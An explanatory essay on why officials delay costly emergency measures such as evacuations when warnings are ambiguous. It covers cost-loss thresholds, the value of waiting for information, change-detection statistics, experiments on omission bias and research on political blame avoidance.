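# Why decision-makers delay costly emergency actions when warnings are unclear

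## When acting on an unclear warning is worth its cost

Officials and managers often have to decide whether to take an emergency measure, such as a lockdown, power cut or evacuation, before anyone knows whether there is an emergency. The warning signs could also have a harmless explanation, and the measure is expensive whether or not the danger is real. Statisticians, economists, meteorologists and psychologists have all studied this kind of choice, often to distinguish sensible delays from mistaken ones.

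Suppose a gauge in the wall of an old dam records more seepage than usual at two in the morning. The wall may be failing, but it has rained for a week and the gauge has given odd readings before. The mayor of the town below can order everyone out, which will certainly stop work in the town for a day and put hospital patients through a risky journey, or she can wait until an engineer inspects the wall at daylight.

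### The terms

The evacuation is a costly emergency action, a protective step with a certain and immediate cost. The gauge reading is an ambiguous warning, evidence of danger that also has a harmless explanation when it arrives. The mayor raises a false alarm if she evacuates the town and the dam holds, and her decision is a miss if she does not evacuate and the dam fails.

Whether an alarm was false depends on what would have happened without action, which is hard to establish when the action removes the danger itself. Measures of this kind tend to look like false alarms afterwards, even when they worked. An evacuation does nothing to the dam, so by the next evening everyone can see whether it was needed. If the mayor had lowered the reservoir instead, the dam would still be standing and nobody could prove that it had been about to fail.

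Delay can also be divided into three parts. Suppose the duty engineer reads the two o'clock record at five and calls the mayor, who immediately understands that the dam may be failing. She orders an evacuation at six, and the last residents reach high ground at ten. The first three hours are recognition delay, the time from the first available warning until those responsible understand that there may be an emergency. The next hour is decision delay, the time from that understanding until the order. The last four are execution delay, the time from the order until the action takes effect. A bolder mayor could have saved at most one of the eight hours, so an inquiry would be wrong to blame the whole delay on her hesitation.

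### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have the oldest worked-out model for deciding when acting on an unclear warning is worth the cost, because farmers and airlines ask them a version of that question every day. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, Richardson traces the model to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström. The American meteorologists J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier published a formal derivation in 1955, and Allan Murphy later used the model widely to evaluate forecasts.

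Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the danger strikes an unprotected town, and p the probability that it will strike. Acting costs C whether or not the danger strikes. Not acting costs L if it strikes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the action threshold, which *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) calls the "critical ratio".

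This version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which it seldom does. Let e be the share of the loss that acting prevents. Acting now costs C plus whatever loss gets through, C + p(1 − e)L on average, while not acting still costs pL. Subtract one from the other and the rule becomes: act when

p > C/(eL)

Richardson derives the same result from a general table of outcomes, describing the threshold as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. Thompson's survey of American farms and businesses gives a rough idea of e in ordinary life. It put their yearly weather losses at $12,685 million, of which adequate warnings could have averted $5,303 million. This makes e about 0.42 for the economy as a whole, though many of the replies were estimates rather than figures from accounts.

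Suppose that evacuating the town below the dam costs 10, a flood without evacuation costs 1,000 in the same unit, and evacuating prevents all of that loss. Then C = 10, L = 1,000, e = 1, and the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. A mayor who evacuates on 100 separate warnings, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, incurs costs of 1,000 and prevents on average one flood loss of 1,000, so she breaks even. Each evacuation was justified on this arithmetic, even though on average 99 of them were for false alarms.

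The ratio of 99 false alarms to 1 flood holds for warnings exactly at the threshold. Roulston and Smith point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that the overall share of false alarms depends on how strong the incoming warnings are, since an official who acts at 1 per cent also acts at 9 per cent. If half of the mayor's two hundred warnings carry a 1 per cent chance and half a 9 per cent chance, she gets ten floods and 190 false alarms, a ratio of 19 to 1 that would still end most political careers.

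A threshold of 1 per cent is low, but ordinary trades have thresholds near it. Richardson collects published ratios of cost to loss: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for the extra fuel that aircraft carry against bad weather, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

Real forecasts show how badly a simple count of right answers serves people with ratios like these. In 1884 John Finley issued 2,803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts in the United States. According to the table kept by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, he correctly warned of 28 tornadoes, raised 72 false alarms and missed 23. He was right 96.6 per cent of the time. A critic replied that a man who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2 per cent. To price the two against each other, CAWCR charges C for every warning, true or false, and L for every miss. With C = 10 and L =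 1,000, someone who followed Finley would have paid 24,000, and someone who followed the critic's forecaster, with his better score, would have paid 51,000. (Seventy-two per cent of Finley's warnings were false, yet he raised false alarms on under 3 per cent of the occasions without a tornado. Writers use "false alarm rate" for either figure, so it pays to check which one is meant.)

The probability needed to justify evacuating rises as e falls. Suppose a second town has one narrow road out, and an evacuation would save only a tenth of what the flood would otherwise destroy. Then e = 0.1, the protectable loss falls from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. At a flood probability of 5 per cent, the first town's mayor should clearly evacuate and the second town's mayor should not, even though both face the same flood with the same evidence. If e is below 0.01, evacuating costs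 more than it could save, so no probability justifies it. Arguments about whether a warning was "strong enough" are therefore often about how much good the measure would have done.

### When waiting pays

The mayor's third option is to wait for the engineer. Suppose the daylight inspection will show for certain whether the dam is failing. Let s be the chance that a failing dam gives way before the inspection is over and the town is clear. This period includes the four hours needed to carry out the evacuation, since people still on the road when the dam gives way are not safe. If she waits, her loss is zero when the dam is sound, L when it fails before the town is clear, and C when the engineer finds the fault in time. Her average loss from waiting is p × [sL + (1 − s)C].

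Suppose the probability of failure is 2 per cent and s, the share of failing dams that give way before the town is clear, is 10 per cent. Evacuating now costs 10, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.02 × (100 + 9), or about 2.2. Under the plain rule the town should evacuate, because 2 per cent is above the 1 per cent threshold, but waiting costs much less. Waiting remains the better choice until s reaches nearly 50 per cent.

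Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists the general form of this argument. They considered a stretch of wilderness that someone wants to build on. Building cannot be undone, the benefits of leaving the land alone are uncertain, and people will know more about them later. They showed that leaving the land alone in this situation has an extra value, which a planner who ignores the chance of learning will overlook. This holds even if nobody dislikes risk. Economists call this the quasi-option value, and the OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step and the opportunity to learn more.

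Arrow and Fisher's reasoning gives extra value to whichever course keeps more choices open, though officials who want more time can easily read it as a general case for delay. In the wilderness example that course is to hold off, but below the dam it is to evacuate, because the mayor can call residents back and deaths from a flood are permanent. The money spent on the evacuation can't be recovered, but the reasoning still favours acting early when the cost is small beside an irreversible loss, as it does when the cost is recoverable.

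Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning once an option has been kept open from the net value of keeping it open. In the dam example, if the probability of failure rises from 2 to 20 per cent and s stays at 10 per cent, the inspection is still worth 8 to a mayor who is going to wait anyway, because four times out of five it saves her an evacuation. But waiting costs 21.8 on average, against 10 for evacuating at once, so it is a mistake even though the information is valuable.

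Information has no value for a decision if it cannot change that decision. If the engineer's best possible news would lower the probability from 20 to 3 per cent, the mayor should evacuate whatever he says, because 3 per cent is still above her threshold. Before agreeing to wait for a study, it helps an official to ask what result would change the decision.

Many warnings arrive as a stream of readings, such as case counts, tremors or pressures, and the official has to judge when the stream has changed. Statisticians call this problem sequential or quickest change detection. The goal is to find the change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises when a reading is more likely in an emergency than on a normal day and falls when it is less likely. The score never goes below zero, so a long quiet spell does not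 offset later bad readings. The alarm sounds when the score passes a fixed level.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, run the CUSUM change-detection method on artificial data in which the average shifts, after 500 readings, by a tenth of the normal spread, too little to see by eye. With the alarm level set at 2, the method detects the shift 60 readings after it happens, or two months later if the readings are daily. Lowering the level to 1, the kind of setting *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) calls "trigger-happy", would have detected the shift sooner but also set off a false alarm at reading 112, long before the shift.

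*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a variant closer to the mayor's problem. It comes from the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev and tracks the probability that the change has already happened. With the alarm set at 0.8, it took about 500 readings to detect a shift of the same small size. These are single illustrative runs, so the gap between 60 and 500 is little evidence of which method is better. The 500-reading run does show how long it can take to become 80 per cent sure of a faint signal, and an official with a threshold of 1 per cent should not wait for that.

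There is a floor under the delay that no method can beat. Xie and colleagues give it, for the case where false alarms are very rare, as roughly

|log α| / D

where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and D measures how well a single reading separates the emergency from normality. For bell-curve readings, D is half the square of the shift, measured in units of the normal spread. Take a shift of one full unit. If the official tolerates one false alarm in a thousand readings, the formula gives a delay of about 14 readings. If she tolerates only one in a million, it gives about 28, so a thousandfold cut in false alarms merely doubles the wait. Halve the size of the shift instead, and the wait quadruples, to about 55. Faint evidence costs far more time than fear of false alarms does, at least in this model, and some recognition delay is therefore nobody's fault. Better instruments would shorten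 it more than braver officials.

### When the loss grows during the wait

The lower limit on detection time is based on the assumption that decision-makers can safely keep watching. Often the damage grows while they wait, as cases do in an epidemic.

Suppose a factory has a 25 per cent chance of leaking solvent into the groundwater. Closing it costs 10 and stops any leak at once. If the leak is real, the damage comes to 20 after one day and doubles each day after that. A laboratory test can show whether there is a leak, and the manager will close the plant only if the result is positive. Waiting for the result therefore costs, on average, a quarter of the damage so far plus a quarter of the cost of closure. That is 7.5 for a one-day test and 12.5 for a two-day test, so waiting is better than closing immediately if the test takes one day, but worse if it takes two.

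| Days until the result | Damage by then if the leak is real | Average cost of waiting | Cost of closing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 160 | 42.5 | 10 |

Waiting for a test is worthwhile if it takes one day but not if it takes two. By the fourth day, waiting costs more than four times as much as closing at once, even though the laboratory result is no more informative than it would have been on the first day. There would be time for a longer test if the damage grew slowly and steadily, but because it doubles, there is almost none. People who have watched the damage for only a day or two will find this hard to believe.

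Waiting can also reduce e, the share of the loss that evacuation prevents. With the original figures of 10 for C and 1,000 for L, if an evacuation would prevent the whole loss today, half of it tomorrow and a tenth of it the day after, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 2 and then to 10. If the probability stays at 5 per cent throughout, the mayor should evacuate today or tomorrow, but not on the third day. If she waits until then, her mistake is not having evacuated on either of the first two days, when the evidence was the same and evacuation would still have been worth its cost. Anyone who judges only her last decision will miss that mistake.

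### What the rule leaves out

The cost-loss rule minimises the average cost over many decisions. That suits an airline, which makes thousands, but a mayor may face a failing dam only once. Thompson considered users with limited capital, whom a run of losses could ruin, and had them act at a lower probability than the average would justify. On rain forecasts for Seattle, a user whose threshold under the plain rule was 40 per cent acted at 25. Richardson reaches the same conclusion by replacing money with utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is to the person concerned, and thinks most people are probably averse to risk. With his version, one can find a threshold even when lives are at stake and nobody wants to price them, by asking a person at what chance of disaster they would just be willing to pay the certain cost of acting.

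False alarms can raise the best threshold for issuing a warning, because people stop listening. Roulston and Smith put prices on Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers losing an hour's work costs $60 and losing three sheep costs $600, so the boy should cry wolf at a 10 per cent chance, even though as many as nine in ten cries would then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three were false. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who obey a warning falls as warnings become more frequent. With a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, the best threshold can then rise to about 30 per cent, which more than halves the average cost. This holds for fairly common dangers and a mildly impatient public. For rare dangers and a very impatient public, the best threshold is also high, but raising it to that level saves less than 5 per cent. Roulston and Smith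 assumed the shape of the compliance curve rather than measuring it, and they say the real one is poorly understood. The effect matters where protection depends on other people obeying, as in an evacuation, and much less where an operator can open a circuit breaker himself.

The rule is harder to apply when advisers disagree on p or L. Forecasters can check a claimed 30 per cent chance of rain against thousands of past days, but no such record exists for the failure of a particular dam. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of failure at 0.5 per cent and the loss at 500, while another says 5 per cent and 5,000. The first expects a loss of 2.5 and the second 250. If evacuation costs 10, both apply the rule correctly, but only the second recommends evacuating. The rule helps them find where they differ, but it can't settle whose estimates are right.

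The rule also assumes that the person choosing bears both C and L, which is usually true of an orchardist but not of a mayor. In a town, shopkeepers and hospital patients bear most of C while the people nearest the river bear L, and their thresholds may differ. A technical memorandum of the US National Weather Service objects to forecasters who say "snow" or "no snow" according to their own idea of what matters, because there are "many users with as many different needs". A mayor, however, cannot leave the choice to each household, because she must give one order for the whole town.

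The official faces different risks from the town, including damage to her reputation, the loss of her job and perhaps a court case. Suppose a false alarm would hurt her half as much as a miss, and a correct decision either way would not hurt her. Her own threshold for acting, calculated the same way, is then one in three, while the town's is one in a hundred. When the probability falls between those figures, waiting is better for her but worse for the town, and choosing to wait for that reason is the simplest form of blame avoidance. Even an official who doesn't consider her career may lean towards waiting if she feels that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing equal or greater harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

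## Omission bias and how well the experiments support it

Suppose doctors warn the mayor that two or three frail hospital patients will probably not survive an evacuation. If she orders one, those deaths result from her order. If she does nothing and the dam fails, many more people die, but the flood causes their deaths. An official with omission bias gives deaths caused by her order more weight than deaths she fails to prevent, so she wants a stronger warning before acting than the cost-loss rule requires. The bias could lengthen decision delay, but it cannot explain the hours before anyone has understood the gauge, because officials don't yet know they have a decision to make.

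Much of the research uses vaccination decisions, in which a parent, like the mayor but on a smaller scale, must weigh a small harm from acting against a larger harm from doing nothing.

### The vaccination experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine fully protects against the disease, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students saw a table of possible vaccine risks, from 0 to 9 deaths per 10,000, with the net reduction in deaths at each level. They named the highest risk at which the government should make vaccination compulsory.

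If only the number of deaths matters, the highest acceptable vaccine risk is 9 deaths per 10,000 children, because the programme still saves one child in 10,000. Nine per cent of the students answered 9 or 10, and 57 per cent answered 1 to 8. Another 23 per cent would tolerate no vaccine risk, which means accepting ten deaths from the disease to avoid one from the vaccine. The rest gave no usable answer. Money doesn't explain these answers, since 46 of the 53 students gave the same limit when the price rose to $10. It mattered much more which children died, as 47 per cent accepted the maximum risk when the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway.

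In a second experiment, 28 students imagined having a one-year-old during a flu epidemic that kills 10 in 10,000 children. They marked the death rates among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child, and the rates at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Ritov and Baron dropped four people who had misunderstood the task, then compared several versions of the story. The table gives the average highest death rate they would accept, per 10,000 vaccinated children, for five of these versions.

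| Version of the story | Own child | Law for all children |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| Some children, nobody can tell which, are vulnerable to the flu | 5.46 | 6.25 |
| Some children, nobody can tell which, are vulnerable to the vaccine | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| The same, with a body chemical given as the cause | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails | 7.13 | 6.83 |

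The third and fourth rows bear most directly on unclear evidence. Students could set their limit at any death rate, and a given rate meant the same danger in every version. The versions in these rows added only that a test could in principle identify the vulnerable children, but that nobody could get it. This information should not have changed the limit. In a follow-up with 22 students, the test existed but worked only at birth, too late for their child. Eight students were still less willing to vaccinate than in the basic case, and one was more willing.

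Not knowing who was vulnerable to the flu had no such effect. When Ritov and Baron put the question to another 30 students, 18 became less likely to vaccinate and three more likely when told that an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine. When the unidentifiable group was at risk from the flu, eight became less likely to vaccinate and ten more likely. People seem to count missing information against a protective measure but overlook similar gaps in what they know about the danger. If officials do the same, the mayor will hesitate more over unanswered questions about the ambulance journey than over unanswered questions about the dam.

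These students also had no option to wait and learn more, so their reluctance can't have been the sensible kind of delay.

The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Accepting at most 5.46 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths means counting one vaccine death as about 1.8 flu deaths. A mayor who inflated the whole cost of an evacuation by that much would act at a risk of 1.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which would change her decision only on the few warnings between those two levels. But a mayor who reasoned like the students who refused any risk would never evacuate if even one patient might die on the road.

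Ritov and Baron got far larger figures when they reversed the question. They told 40 students how many children in 100,000 the vaccine would kill and asked how many flu deaths would persuade them to vaccinate. The average answer was 2,584 for 10 vaccine deaths, or about 258 to 1, and 10,693 for 1,000 vaccine deaths, or about 11 to 1. A single extreme answer can distort these averages, since one student who wrote 100,000, meaning never, would add 2,500. Even so, a ratio that is 1.8 on one questionnaire and 258 on another is no guide to how much extra evidence an official will want.

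### Lying, keeping quiet and treating a patient

Ritov and Baron asked students to make a choice themselves, but other experiments ask people to judge what someone else did, as voters and inquiries judge officials. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who is due to play Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it, and he wants Lendl to get a stomach ache. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it unprompted.

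Sixty-five per cent of the students rated John's silence as less immoral than either form of recommendation, and only one person rated an omission as worse. Most of those who rated silence and recommendation differently thought that John had caused less of the harm by keeping quiet. One wrote, "John doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow". In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing while they blame the wrong driver, and 68 per cent judged the silence less harshly.

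Another excuse was that the harm would have happened even if the person had not been there. In a story about a soldier who keeps a radio message from getting through, about half of 27 students judged him less harshly when the harm would have happened without him. This excuse suits a passer-by better than a mayor, because the town elected the mayor to be there.

The bias was smaller when Spranca and colleagues asked people to make a choice themselves. Forty-eight participants considered an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure that would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. They rated both options as a physician, as the patient and as a public-health official deciding for many patients, then again with the two percentages swapped. They preferred inaction when it was more dangerous in 13 per cent of comparisons,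 and the procedure when it was more dangerous in 2 per cent. This shows a bias towards inaction, but in most comparisons people did not prefer the riskier option.

### Pooled results and a replication

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 13 articles in a meta-analysis whose method they had registered publicly in advance. On average, people judged omissions more leniently than matching acts, with an effect of g = 0.45, a little under half the standard deviation of people's answers. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person judging an omission is more lenient than about two thirds of the people judging the matching act. The plausible range for g is 0.14 to 0.77, which corresponds to between just over half and nearly four fifths of those people. Tests for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing studies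 to go unpublished, gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections.

Omission bias was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, as in the tennis and brain-damage experiments. The evidence on decisions is more relevant to explaining delay, but it is also weaker.

The studies' results also differ by far more than chance would explain. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a conference poster from the same project, Yeung, Yay and Feldman attributed 94 per cent of the variation between results to real differences between studies, and noted that some studies had found no effect or the reverse. The average effect fell from 0.80 in the poster to 0.45 in the article. Both count 13 articles and 21 samples, so most of the drop probably comes from how the team extracted and combined the numbers.

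The poster also reported larger effects when the same people see both the act and the omission. Critics had suspected this, because seeing the two side by side encourages people to find a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this with a preregistered replication of the tennis and witness stories, in which 313 American online workers each read only one ending per story. Those who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations.

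This answers the suspicion about side-by-side comparison but raises another problem. Spranca and colleagues had shown everyone both endings so that nobody would imagine a nastier John in the ending where he speaks. In the replication, people did read more intention into the acts than the omissions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about character rather than a bias. People can make the same kind of guess about an official who does nothing about an alarming reading, taking her for confused or slow when she was neither.

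### The dispute over vaccination

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, asked 103 students and 192 other adults the vaccine question with the risks of disease and vaccine balanced. Someone with omission bias should refuse at those odds, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Two further experiments traced the earlier results partly to the answer scales, which could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not. The gap between 1.8 and 258 in Ritov and Baron's own data gives some support to this criticism.

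Connolly and Reb also offered another explanation, that people's intentions followed the regret they expected to feel if their choice turned out badly. This pushed some towards vaccinating and others away from it. Few mentioned acting or not acting as a reason. Connolly and Reb concluded that there is no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important part in vaccination decisions.

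Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that showed the bias again under what they considered proper methods. They conceded that people differed a good deal and that some leaned towards acting. The bias also seemed to depend more on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly than on whether he acts at all. An injection directly kills the child who receives it, whereas an evacuation order kills indirectly, for example when someone's heart fails on a bumpy road, so on this account the mayor should feel less reluctance than the parent. The case of an engineer who cuts the power to a patient's ventilator is closer to the parent's.

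Connolly and Reb disagree with Baron and Ritov less than the titles of their papers suggest. Connolly and Reb showed that most people will vaccinate when the risks are equal. Baron and Ritov argued that a substantial biased minority is enough to cause concern, and Ritov and Baron had already said in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias. That seems inconsistent with their first experiment, in which 80 per cent set their limit below 9, though a limit of 7 or 8 may only reflect caution about the figures. A biased minority matters for vaccination because nearly everybody needs to take part. When one mayor decides for a town, the share of biased people is roughly the chance that the mayor is biased.

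Evidence from real parents is thinner. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed 200 subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine, and about half replied. Parents who refused the vaccine were more likely than other parents to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They may therefore have been applying the ordinary rule to different probabilities, as the two advisers at the dam did. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020) also found no evidence that omission bias affects how people perceive or recall vaccine information.

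Another dispute is whether this reluctance is a bias at all. Ritov and Baron argue that if acting kills 5 people and not acting kills 10, all drawn at random from the same population, each of them would want you to act. That holds for children who face the same two risks, but not below the dam, where the hospital patients bear the danger of the journey and families by the river bear the danger of the flood. The patients might sensibly vote to stay. Officials have made a similar case for inaction about a real decision. Ritov and Baron cite a 1972 argument against seeding hurricanes to weaken them, which was that the remaining damage would fall on different people, for whom the decision-makers would then be responsible. Part of what looks like omission bias in an emergency may be a view about when it is acceptable to endanger some people to protect others.

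### Status quo, defaults and what is normal

People also tend to keep things as they are (status quo bias) and to end up with whatever happens if they choose nothing (the default effect). Either can result from inattention or a wish to avoid effort, without any thought about harm. In most experiments and most emergencies, omission bias and these two tendencies all favor doing nothing, because doing nothing keeps things as they are. To separate them, an experimenter needs a situation that will change unless someone steps in.

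Suppose a town's plan starts the evacuation at six o'clock unless the mayor cancels it. A mayor who is attached to the status quo will cancel, while one who dislikes causing harm by acting will let the evacuation go ahead. Ritov and Baron report that they had run comparisons of this kind elsewhere, asking people whether they would act to prevent a change and how they would feel if they failed to. The critical difference was between acting and not acting, rather than between keeping and changing the status quo. If that holds for officials, the reluctance that delays an evacuation order could also keep them from cancelling an evacuation that starts automatically.

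Another possible explanation for omission bias is a preference for whatever is usual. In *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Prentice and Koehler argue that people who assign blame in legal cases favour normal conduct, and that omission bias is sometimes confused with this preference. Baron and Ritov found a small normality bias in their data but judged that it could not explain the omission bias. In an emergency, which course counts as normal may depend on who is choosing.

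### Whether an official is expected to act

In some jobs, doing nothing is the unusual choice. Crowds expect a goalkeeper to dive at a penalty, so if he stands still and the ball goes in, he has to explain why he didn't dive. Similarly, a football coach whose team keeps losing has to explain why he left the side unchanged.

In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) asked people to evaluate a decision about a production process. People preferred changing the process to leaving it alone when they did not know the outcome, but turned against the change once they learned that leaving it alone would have done better. The 1990 paper cites earlier work in which people leaned towards acting when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. Jamison and colleagues found that even the regret people imagined for John and the witness was slightly greater when they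 had kept quiet, the opposite of what earlier research on regret would predict.

The evidence on responsibility is mixed. In the brain-damage experiment, the gap in favour of inaction was 23 points on a 200-point scale when students imagined themselves as a public-health official, against 11 as a physician and 14 as the patient. The differences between roles could be due to chance, but they show no sign of a reversal. The meta-analysis, after adjustment for its small number of studies, did find some indication that responsibility matters. The poster reports a stronger bias when the decision-maker had no clear responsibility for the person at risk, but only in one of two statistical models.

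Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe an argument from earlier work that people hold authorities more responsible than those of lower status, because each role comes with its own expectations. They cite Haidt and Baron's *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (1996) as part of the support for this. If so, an official whose role includes protecting the town would find it harder to excuse herself by saying she merely let something happen.

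What a mayor is expected to do also depends on the town's emergency plan. Normally her job is to keep the town running, so she has to justify closing it. If the plan requires evacuation at a certain gauge reading, the order becomes routine at that point, and she has to justify holding back. The plan doesn't cover an ambiguous warning. Her duty to protect people then favours acting, while the habit of keeping the town running favours waiting, and the experiments give no firm basis for predicting which will prevail. The tendency towards inaction should be strongest where there is no written rule for when to act.

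Ritov and Baron, Spranca and colleagues, Connolly and Reb, and Jamison and colleagues recruited students, other adults and online workers. None of them tested working emergency managers, and an imagined public-health official with exact percentages is a poor substitute for one. Real officials have training, colleagues and legal duties, which may weaken the bias, but they also face real deaths and names they will remember, which may strengthen it. The samples are a better guide to the people who will judge the mayor afterwards, since voters, jurors and newspaper readers are also ordinary people reading about someone else's choice. The measured effect is larger when people judge others' choices than when they make their own, and *The Omission Strategy* proposes that people prefer harmful omissions in their own choices because of how others morally judge acts.

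## Blame for acting too soon and for acting too late

If the people who evaluate officials judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, an official who wants to keep her job has a reason to wait even if she has no omission bias herself. The mayor of the town below the dam may be sure that evacuating is right and still expect voters to blame her for a needless evacuation, whereas they could blame a flood on the rain or the dam's builders. If she waits for that reason, the decision delay leaves the town less time to evacuate.

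Fear of blame could also make a mayor evacuate early, because a town will be much angrier if she leaves people below a failing dam than if she disrupts a working day unnecessarily. Research is divided on whether officials are more afraid of blame for acting too soon or too late, although they are usually assumed to be more afraid of acting too soon.

### Why politicians fear blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to respond more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. To avoid blame, he wrote, politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to someone else, or join whichever side is winning. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver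 (2013) added that politicians like to attack their opponents because people pay more attention to negative messages, so a mayor who makes a mistake can expect a rival to point it out.

Weaver's theory does not by itself predict delay, because voters who are sensitive to losses should mind deaths in a flood more than a lost day's trade. To explain delay, the theory needs the further assumption that officials are blamed more surely or more quickly for a false alarm than for failing to act before a disaster.

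In *The Blame Game* (2011), Hood sorted the methods of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational methods try to shape how people see events, by winning the argument, changing the subject or keeping a low profile. Agency methods change who is responsible, for example by delegating a decision that may go wrong. Policy methods change how the organisation operates to leave critics little to fault, such as by following a protocol to the letter, deciding as a group or no longer offering a risky service.

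On the night of the gauge reading, the mayor could ask a committee of engineers to decide, order another inspection, or follow the emergency plan word for word although it doesn't cover doubtful readings. An observer couldn't tell whether she took these steps to avoid blame or to protect the town, since asking for an inspection can be the right choice. The research note *On credit and blame* makes a similar complaint about the whole field, where writers constantly invoke credit and blame although neither motive is well understood.

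Delegating can also expose the person who receives the decision to blame. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which elected officials became more willing to hold public managers responsible only when they saw data showing poor performance. A duty engineer who expects this has his own reason to pass the gauge reading up without a recommendation.

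Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which follows a failure. Only the anticipatory kind can delay an order. The reactive kind makes the delay harder to study, because after a disaster everyone involved has an interest in what the record shows about who knew what, and when. Hood does not think all blame avoidance is harmful, since arguments over blame can help establish who was responsible.

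### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested part of the argument on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending there on natural disasters in the previous three years. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They also adjusted for each county's usual political leanings, the national mood in each year and the party's previous result, so that existing support for the party would not be mistaken for a response to the spending.

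Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000, while the estimate for preparedness was close to zero. They also calculated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages over the projects the government funded, and additional projects would probably have saved less. Spending did not follow the savings, and may have followed the votes. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and before the 2004 election it spent about 5 cents.

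They considered several explanations. One is that voters can't see what a flood would have done without flood defences, so they don't know whom to thank. A mayor who lowers a reservoir after a warning has the same difficulty. Their data gave more support to another explanation, though. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than flood defences did. Voters may simply like receiving money, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how they judge prevention.

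These elections also give no evidence that voters punish anyone for acting too soon. Preparedness cost about a dollar per person over three years, which few people would notice, while every shopkeeper in town notices an evacuation. Healy and Malhotra also found no clear evidence that voters punished the president's party for the damage itself. Counties that had suffered more were slightly less likely to back that party, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The difference roughly doubled when they counted only damage from the last year before the election. They studied presidents, and voters may well be less forgiving towards a mayor whose own town has flooded.

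Later work disputes the main finding too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who concluded that voters want preparedness more than legislators think, and that legislators fail to use this support. Both findings can hold if people favour preparedness when asked but forget it when they vote. In that case, the forgetting would matter more to an official deciding whether to act in an emergency.

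### Preventing the danger or preventing the blame

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied situations in which fear of blame encourages protective action. They started from American counterterrorism spending and suspected that officials guard against the attacks that would bring them the most blame, even when other attacks are more likely.

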